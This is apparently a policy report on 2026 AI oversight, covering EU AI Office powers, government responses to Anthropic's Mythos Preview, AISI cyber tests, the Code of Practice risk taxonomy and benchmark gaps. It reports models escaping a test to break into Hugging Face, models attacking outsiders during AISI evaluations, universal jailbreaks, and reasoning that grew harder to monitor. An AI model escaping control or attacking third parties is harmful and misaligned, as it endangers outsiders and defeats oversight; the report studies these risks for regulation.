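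The AI Office now has some sources of information that do not depend on a developer's candour: a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a complaints tool for the public, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower channel is the most promising for incidents inside a laboratory. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications between models during tests in May and let training continue. If the channel had existed and an employee worried by that decision had trusted it, they could have alerted the AI Office two months before the breach.

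### Models that are still in the laboratory

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. Huxiu sets out the argument that it may not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and developers' duties apply to models they have placed on the EU market. A model that escapes during an internal test, and that its developer never meant to release, might therefore fall outside the rules however dangerous it is.

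There are also good arguments that the Office can evaluate models before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, so safety duties apply during development. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training compute, which can happen well before release. Stan describes the new powers as allowing pre-release evaluation.

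Herbosch considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. One of the models was OpenAI's flagship, which probably matters because OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the breach if only an experimental model had been involved.

Article 92 is worth less if the AI Office can act only once a model is on the market. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. With that limit, the AI Office could not have tested the model then either. It could use its power to correct problems only after release, when customers already depend on the model and withdrawing it is most costly.

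### Hungary's proposal

In October 2026 Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would work inside AI companies while models were still being developed and tested. They would assess each model's risks and could slow or stop its development if they judged it too dangerous. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea again at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). He said that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives.

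An expert who saw the test logs every day would not have to wait for an incident report or a blog post to learn of a problem, and might have questioned the unusual communications in May. The idea also has some support in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Tanács cited his essay as a similar proposal. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes.

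FAST would need powers that the AI Office does not clearly have. Article 92 provides access to a model but does not let officials work inside the company, and Article 93 deals mainly with whether a model may stay on the market. A right to halt development would probably need new legislation. It would be hard to enforce in California, where much of the work takes place, except by threatening to keep the finished model out of Europe.

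Placing six experts at each of five developers would also take 30 people, nearly as many as the whole evaluation unit has now. They would have to be good enough to follow the work of some of the best-paid engineers in the world, and working among those engineers for years would expose them to cultural capture. Rotating them between companies every few months would reduce that risk, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes an inside observer useful. A cheaper first step would be to place two or three people at one willing company and see whether they learn of problems before the AI Office does.

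## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: how ready governments were for one model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to make generally available because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Governments had to respond to the same model in the same few weeks, which makes them easier to compare.

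### Who had access, and when

- 7 April: Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of large banks about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).
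- Mid-April: AISI, which had tested the model before its release, published its results. British ministers cited them in their open letter to businesses.
- 21 April: Axios reported that the NSA was using the model and that the US testing centre, then called CAISI, was reportedly testing it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect federal networks, power grids and banks, had received a briefing but no access.
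- Around the end of April: AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
- May: AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.
- 2 June: President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber security. The same day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.
- Second week of June: CISA received full access, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).
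- 12 June: The US government barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- 21 July: *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve had gone at least three months without access to Mythos Preview.
- 2 August: The EU's AI Office gained the power to demand access to models.

No EU institution received the model for testing that spring.

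### What AISI tested

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began with capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. It gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the two harder levels. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

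The model then attempted The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. It took over the whole network in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the token limit. It failed on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

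GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded on 71.4% of attempts at expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs. The 2.8-point gap on expert tasks is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between AISI's two published figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%.

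### How much ten runs can show

Two successes in ten runs suggest a success rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The lower end is the rate p at which a model would succeed at least twice in ten independent runs only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.0252

The upper end is the rate at which it would succeed no more than twice only 2.5% of the time:

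(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 + 45p²(1 − p)^8 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.556

GPT-5.5 might therefore complete the attack once in 40 runs or in more than half of them. The same method gives these intervals for AISI's other results:

| Model | Completed runs of The Last Ones | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May update | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
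| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These results don't show whether GPT-5.5 is better than the first version of Mythos Preview. Even the newer version's improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 runs would still split at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

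Twenty successes in 100 runs would narrow the interval to between 13% and 29%. But a run that used all 100 million tokens would cost at least $2,500 before discounts, and 100 such runs would cost at least $250,000. Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

Whether the extra runs are worth the money depends on the decision they would inform. Two successes were enough to justify a warning, because they showed the model could carry out the attack under test conditions. An official who wanted to restrict one model and not the other would need many more runs.

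The AI Security Institute (AISI) apparently ran its first test on an early version of Mythos Preview, another weakness that more runs would not have fixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes this version from the much stronger one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. AISI received the newer version only after publishing its first report, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the stronger results. British ministers had therefore based their warnings to businesses on results that understated what the model could do.

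### Was the alarm overdone?

AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off security alerts, so AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and already generally available. Other sceptics added that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe.

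Epoch AI distinguished between two abilities that people tend to conflate in this argument. One is exploiting a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in this ability (90% interval of three to thirteen months). GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The evidence for the other ability, finding flaws, is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100m of free use, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked software library, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools.

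The sceptics have a good case against some of the claims about finding flaws, but a weaker one against the warnings. Telling banks to fix their systems faster takes little effort and helps against any attacker. The advice would have been sound even if Mythos Preview had been only slightly better than earlier models.

### How Washington responded

IFP called the federal government "largely unprepared" and described a multi-agency task force that the White House hastily set up in the days after the announcement. IFP was arguing for a larger testing centre, so it had a reason to stress the disorder.

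White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett defended the meeting with the banks as appropriate. The executives were already in Washington for other meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). There was also a specific reason to involve the banks, which feared an outage that would stop them from sending money (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*).

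A defender of the response could add that the NSA had the model, the testing centre was apparently examining it, and banks received a warning on the day of the announcement. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But much of this depended on Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, the banks would have had no time to prepare.

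Access also had little to do with agencies' responsibilities. JPMorganChase had the model from the first day, while the Federal Reserve, which supervises the company, was warning banks about the model but could not examine it. CISA waited about two months for access, and even then, Defense One reported, the White House office in charge of cyber policy had not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model.

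### What the order of 2 June changed

The White House order set up a voluntary process for testing models before release. The head of the NSA decides how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose which "trusted partners" receive the model early. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

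The order's 30 days end when a model is released to other trusted partners, not when it is released to the public, as news reports often said. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not plan to release publicly. Under the order, the government could have had it from about 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic's partners did. That is enough time for AISI's automated tests and some follow-up, but perhaps not for weeks of expert probing.

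The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Getting companies to share what they find may be difficult. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a lawyer's warning that banks could face regulators or lawsuits if they gave details of their flaws to the new hub, Gold Eagle.

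The order did not specify what should happen if a model turned out too dangerous. It ruled out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence, and it gave the testing centre no named role. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the centre had been told to take down its notice of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order.

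Ten days later the government used a different power, issuing an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a great deal to lose. Still, the new benchmarking process was not due until August, so the government acted before it had the test meant to guide such decisions.

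Two weeks later, officials let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), which called the regulatory environment "ad hoc".

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Axios, the framework covered only closed models, did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and assigned the reviews to officials from several agencies instead of a single office. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewing models this late should reduce the problem AISI had with an early version,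 but it leaves less time to act on a bad result.

### Access, staff or a route to a decision

Britain had access to Mythos Preview and people able to test it. It could also turn test results into public advice quickly, because AISI works with the NCSC, which advises businesses. But it had no way to turn them into a binding decision. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and it could release the model even though a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

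British access also depended on the US government. As worded, the 12 June directive covered AISI's staff as well as Anthropic's customers. AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, when the model acted against outsiders, but the August framework didn't make clear whether foreign governments would get early access to future models.

The evidence suggests that the main weakness in the United States was the lack of an established way to use test results in decisions. The government had the model, and at least two agencies had people who could examine it, but no settled process connected those agencies to CISA, the Federal Reserve or the officials who later restricted Anthropic's newer models. Even after CISA received the model, it lacked instructions. Staffing was also a problem. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told Congress that resources were "more limited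 than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the cuts had delayed CISA's access to the model.

For the EU, the clearest cause is lack of access. Anthropic had not given the AI Office the model, and the office could not yet demand it. From August the EU had, on paper, the best route to a decision, because the Commission's orders are binding. But the office had no model to test in the spring, so there is no evidence from that period on whether its small evaluation unit could have run an assessment like AISI's.

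## Europe's list of systemic risks: turning a legal taxonomy into tests

The AI Office can test a model, but it first has to decide which harms to test for. The EU lists these harms in its voluntary Code of Practice.

A regulator uses a list like this, or risk taxonomy, for several purposes. It sets the scope of the work, since a developer can fairly object to spending weeks on a harm that the law doesn't cover. It helps managers assign staff and money, as when the Commission divided its 2025 AI safety contracts mostly by type of risk. Testers use its definitions to choose tests. A common list also makes companies comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), for example, compares developers' own risk frameworks, including xAI's, with the Code's requirements. Finally, officials can check the list for risks that nobody has a test for.

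### What is on the list

The list is Appendix 1 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It uses the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires that a risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products other companies build on a model.

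The appendix first names five types of risk: to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. These are too broad to test. It then specifies four risks that developers following the Code must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** a model makes attacks or accidents significantly easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
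- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They list candidates under the five types, using examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to mental health, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. They then consider the characteristics of each risk, including how quickly harm could occur and whether it could be reversed, and decide for themselves which candidates are systemic.

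Later in the process, a developer must define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four specified risks, which help determine whether the risk is acceptable. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The appendix also lists 37 possible sources of risk, in three groups that call for different kinds of testing.

| Source of risk | Entries | Examples | How to examine it |
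|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what a model can do | 14 | Hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight, copying itself | Get the model's best performance on hard tasks |
| Propensities: what a model tends to do | 10 | Discriminatory bias, inventing facts, lawlessness, colluding with other models | Watch its behaviour in many situations without telling it how to behave |
| Affordances and other circumstances | 13 | Access to tools, number of users, weak security, how the developer releases it | Inspect the product, the company and the market |

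AISI's accident in July 2026 shows why the distinction is useful. Its testers were measuring hacking capability when two models attacked outsiders. That behaviour fits the Code's definition of lawlessness, which includes disregard for other people's legally protected interests. A laboratory that tests only capabilities can measure how well a model hacks without learning whom it will attack.

The Code acknowledges that the risks on its list overlap. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the incident had features of both cyber offence and loss of control. An office that gives each risk to a separate team has to decide which team investigates such a case, or each may leave it to the other.

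### From six risks to four

Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the safety chapter over nine months, with several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) invited comments on a separate section, "Taxonomy of systemic risks". The first draft named six risks: the four in the final version, plus the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination, which the final version does not list separately.

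The final Code still includes automated AI research and discrimination, but gives them less weight. Automated AI research is one of the 14 capabilities it lists and part of its definition of loss of control. Discrimination is one of the examples developers use when looking for further risks, and discriminatory bias is one of the ten listed propensities.

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would be covered. They also wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Discrimination fits that legal definition poorly because much simpler software can also discriminate.

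There is also a practical argument for a short list. Each specified risk needs scenarios, tests, tiers and usually an outside evaluator, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. If ten developers each assess one model for four risks, the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit has 40 assessments to check. With six risks, it has 60. Some harms are also harder to measure before release. A tester can find out by then whether a model helps with hacking, but whether it discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how an employer uses it.

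### Were fundamental rights sidelined?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the problem is the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The idea comes from finance, where a risk is systemic because failures spread through connected institutions, regardless of the qualities of any single bank. By that reasoning, an ordinary model can cause systemic harm if enough organisations depend on it. If many employers and lenders use the same biased model, the same people may be turned down everywhere, which is worse than being treated unfairly more than once by chance.

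They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. It selects platforms by reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, and lists harm to fundamental rights as one of four categories of systemic risk. Reach is easier to measure than capability and more closely related to how many people a biased system could affect.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a similar imbalance in the rules for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Code requires extensive measures against misuse, while the Act does too little about agents' effects on privacy and fairness.

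Other parts of the AI Act deal with rights where people use AI. Organisations that use high-risk systems, including some for credit scoring, will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. But these assessments begin only on 2 December 2027, 16 months after the Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Rijo also describes a Commission method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. The method does not average across rights, so good results on privacy cannot offset bad ones on discrimination. Harms to rights can therefore be assessed in a structured way, although this method relies more on judgement than on tests.

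A short list makes sense as a set of priorities for a small office that has to test models before release. Letting the developer decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk of its own model is harder to defend, since the developer saves work if the answer is no. The AI Office could limit this problem with little effort by comparing the reasons different developers give for leaving rights off their lists.

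### Lists made for other jobs

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, by Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), reports that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist. Their company, Eticas, sells AI audits and has its own 70-entry taxonomy. AI risk taxonomies differ most in the criterion they use to sort risks, which largely determines what each is useful for.

| List | Sorted by | Size | Most useful for |
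|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Severity and link to the most advanced models | 4 specified risks, 5 broad types | Setting duties that every covered developer must meet |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Cause and subject area | Over 1,700 entries | Checking whether another list has missed something |
| AIR 2024 | What laws and company policies already restrict | 314 risk types | Comparing rules between countries and companies |
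| International AI Safety Report 2026 | How the harm arises | 3 categories | Explaining the field and choosing a kind of response |
| China's TC260 framework | Source of the risk | Not comparable | Deciding who has to fix a problem |

The MIT repository collects entries from earlier taxonomies and classifies them separately by subject and by cause, such as whether a person or an AI was responsible and whether the harm was intended. It is a good reference, but it would make a poor work plan. If each entry took one person two weeks to test, the AI Office's 36 evaluators would need about two years to test them all once, and they would find many near-duplicates.

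AIR 2024 draws its risk types from government regulations and companies' own policies. A regulator can use it to see where a company forbids something the law allows, or the reverse. Largely the same team turned it into a benchmark, AIR-Bench, and found that models differ considerably in how well they meet such rules. This method misses new dangers until a government or company writes a rule about them.

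The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use calls for safeguards and policing, malfunctions call for better engineering, and systemic risks, which are harms from widespread use such as lost jobs, call for social or economic policy. "Systemic" means something different in EU law. Help with a biological weapon is a systemic risk under the Code but malicious use in the international report. Officials who miss this difference when comparing the two documents could conclude that one of them leaves out weapons.

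TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025. The framework sorts risks by source, which helps to assign responsibility because a fault in training data needs a different fix from careless use of a sound model. This sorting is less helpful for judging the total danger to elections, for example, because that danger may have several sources and so appear in several places.

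A regulator can use more than one list, as long as it records how the entries correspond. Eticas maps its own entries to 18 laws, standards and other taxonomies and marks how close each match is. One test can then provide evidence under several sets of rules.

### Which entries have tests

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well common public benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find which benchmarks the companies used. They left out tests of pure coding and mathematics and kept five benchmarks that seemed relevant to the Code. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, to see whether its coverage was better. Together, the six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions.

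The researchers used a language model to label the questions because there were too many to sort by hand in a reasonable time. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Three models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the full set because its labels agreed best with the experts'. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

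| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to invent facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
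| Colluding with other AI models | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI models | 0 |

Three of the five empty categories are capabilities central to loss of control, and the other two concern how models behave towards one another. Public benchmarks therefore gave the AI Office almost no way to test for loss of control, one of its four specified risks. Discrimination, which is no longer a separate item on the legal list, was among the best-covered categories, though 96% of the questions about it came from a single benchmark, BBQ.

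The counts are approximate, because the language model missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. The check is also weak evidence about rare categories, because if only 31 questions in the set concern hacking, a sample of 597 would contain on average about 0.1 of them. The model's good overall agreement with the experts therefore comes almost entirely from common categories such as invented facts. The researchers argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain. That is reasonable for the empty categories, since a multiple-choice exam could hardly test whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

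The study took 115,700 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the test itself has only about 14,000. Most of the rest appear to be training questions distributed with it, which developers don't use for scoring. They inflate the total for questions that test whether a model makes things up, because the study often put ordinary factual questions in that category.

The researchers also worked from a list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code has 14 and 10. Their list lacks the capability concerning serious infringements of fundamental rights, so the study cannot show whether any benchmark covers it.

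The study covers only public exam-style benchmarks. Other tests exist, since AISI had been testing models on self-replication since 2023 and developers commission confidential tests from groups such as METR. The results are still useful for deciding what to fund. A government with money for a few new tests gains little from another set of questions that check whether models invent facts, and much more from tests of oversight evasion or collusion that other governments could also run.

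The study's total for harmful manipulation is misleading. To estimate coverage of the four specified risks, the researchers decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each risk and added up the questions about them. Harmful manipulation came to 88.2% and loss of control to 0.4%. But about 94% of the manipulation total comes from questions about invented facts and bias, and a question with two labels counts twice. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the set, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of those are also exam questions, while the Code is particularly concerned with manipulation over the course of a conversation.

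### Harmful manipulation, from definition to decision

The Code defines harmful manipulation and requires developers to test for it, but it doesn't prescribe a test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe how to get from a named risk to a grade. The first step is a probe, a procedure for trying to cause the harm in one particular way. Each probe produces a measurement, which the auditor converts into a severity from 0 to 5 using bands set beforehand. The worst severity determines the grade, from A to E. A separate flag records whether the problem was isolated or widespread.

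The worked example is the leaking of personal data. The tester puts an email address into a conversation and checks whether the model later reveals it. An early version of GPT-4 never did so when simply asked. After seeing one example of a leak, it revealed the address in 51% of trials, and after three examples, in 84%. These results have severities of 1, 4 and 5, so the grade is E and the flag is "systemic". The average leak rate, 45%, would have hidden the most useful finding, that a few examples were enough to defeat the model's protection. The figures come from a published benchmark, so the example shows how the grading works, not how well Eticas tests a live system.

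The severity bands also reflect judgements. The highest band starts at a leak rate of 60% for data that a user has typed in, but at 30% for data that the model memorised in training, because the people concerned don't know that they are exposed. Eticas publishes these bands but keeps those for most other risks private. A regulator could not rely on grades from a private scale because it could not check or defend them.

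Eticas has not published the same chain for manipulation, but a regulator could build one. The first step is to narrow the definition. The Code covers distortion rather than persuasion through accurate arguments. The tester has to decide whether a true but one-sided message counts as manipulation, and whether it matters that the person doesn't know they are talking to a machine.

The **threat model** might describe a group that wants to change the result of a referendum. The group obtains personal data about voters, sets up accounts that pose as local people, holds thousands of conversations, and avoids detection until polling day. The AI model could help at every stage, but it would help most with the conversations, so the test concentrates on those.

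The **test** is an experiment with volunteers. Some talk to the model about an unrelated subject, while others talk to a version told to change their view on a made-up referendum. The researchers then compare how many people in each group would vote yes. Small effects require large groups. If about half would vote yes anyway, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level, requires roughly this many people in each group:

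n ≈ 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02² = 9,800

Three probes and a comparison group would therefore require about 39,000 participants. This is feasible, since AISI has run a persuasion experiment with more than 76,000, but it would take psychologists and a budget for participants as well as engineers. Manipulation matters more if it lasts, but a follow-up survey a month later to check this would not fit into the 20 working days that the Code suggests.

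Suppose that the experiment gave the following results. The figures and the severity bands are invented.

| Probe | Shift in votes | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arguments | 1 point | 1 (under 2 points) |
| Arguments tailored with personal data | 4 points | 3 (2 to 5 points) |
| Tailored arguments with fabricated evidence | 6 points | 5 (over 5 points) |

The worst result gives a grade of E. Two of the three probes reach severity 3 or more, so the flag would again be "systemic". The average shift of 3.7 points would have looked like a moderate problem.

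To act on a grade, a developer needs a **threshold**. Under the Code, the developer must set measurable tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and must allow a safety margin for errors such as failing to draw out the model's full ability in testing. For manipulation, the size of the audience matters as well as the size of the shift, because a four-point shift changes 400 votes among 10,000 people and 400,000 among ten million. The Code allows tiers to include estimates of risk as well as capability, so a developer could set a stricter limit for a model that has a very large audience or that anybody can download.

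The developer first decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, or add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead. In this example, it might block requests to impersonate voters and then repeat the third probe while a skilled team tries to get around the block. The AI Office can challenge the result, but its arguments will be much stronger if it knows why the top band begins at five points rather than eight.

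### Who can add a risk

A risk can be added to the four specified ones only by revising the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included recommendations to the AI Office for reviewing and adapting the Code. With the final version, the drafters proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments.

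If the length of cyber task that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about 28-fold in the two years between reviews. Broad categories such as cyber offence would still apply, but the tests and tiers under them would be out of date. It therefore helps that developers must review their own frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or a change in a model casts doubt on them.

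The AI Office and other bodies can also draw attention to a new danger more quickly, without changing the four risks. When developers that follow the Code look for further risks, they must take into account relevant information from the Office, its scientific panel and any other body the Office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of testing institutes. If one of these bodies warns of a new danger, every such developer must consider the warning, but each still decides whether the danger is a systemic risk of its own model.

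The drafters worried that the AI Office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments at the frontier, so they recommended a separate foresight unit. The Office has since done some of this work. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. The automation of AI research was one of the two risks that lost their separate entries after the first draft, and the review could help make the case for restoring it. The Forum also gives rights groups a place to argue that discrimination should have its own entry, although it only advises.

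Eticas updates its taxonomy in numbered versions. A new entry starts as "emerging" and stays internal until it has a stable definition and links to other frameworks. Risks from AI agents entered this way in version 1.1 and became a public category in version 1.2. Old entries keep their web addresses, and each audit records which version it used. A regulator would benefit from doing the same. If the definition of manipulation changed in 2027, officials would need to know whether a company's worse grade in 2028 came from its model or from the new wording.

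A private company can make such changes whenever it likes. A regulator has to consult and give developers time to adapt, but it could publish a list of emerging risks that carry no duties yet. Testers could start building tests for those risks before the next revision, and developers would have some warning.

### A public list of developers' choices

In the manipulation example, no experiment can determine what counts as distortion, where the top band begins, or whether to wait for a follow-up survey. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, and wants the next revision of the Code to include it. The list could follow the Code's own stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release.

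One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring had become, but not how much of that loss is acceptable.

A list of harms would record this case under loss of control, if at all, whereas a list of choices would show OpenAI's answer alongside those of its competitors. If four companies refused to release a model below a certain level of monitorability and a fifth released one, officials would know which company to question and about what. They could also see whether a company had relaxed its position from one model to the next.

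The proposal would not show the AI Office which answer is right, and companies might respond with standard paragraphs written by lawyers. The Office could make such responses less likely by asking for specifics, such as the result that would have changed the decision. It would also need a few people who know evaluations well enough to keep the list of choices up to date, because new testing methods bring new choices. The first version would be cheap to produce, since Martino Lena found all her examples in public documents.

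## Weapons knowledge: how specialist agencies contribute to AI testing

An AI engineer can find out whether a model will answer a question about weapons, but usually can't tell whether the answer is dangerous. Testers at the AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards against biological misuse on one leading model, and more than seven hours on a model released six months later. The institute points out that these times don't show whether the information the models gave was accurate, or whether a beginner could have used it.

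The weapons risk that the EU's Code of Practice covers depends on what a would-be weapons maker lacks. A model that repeats a textbook adds little, because anyone can get the textbook. An unremarkable-looking comment that corrects a common mistake could help a great deal, and only someone who knows where people go wrong would notice it. Much of this knowledge is secret in the nuclear field, while in biology it is more often just rare, and much of it is manual skill that people learn through laboratory practice.

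### Nuclear testing in a classified setting

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA had been running adversarial tests on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 to see whether the model would give away dangerous nuclear information. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

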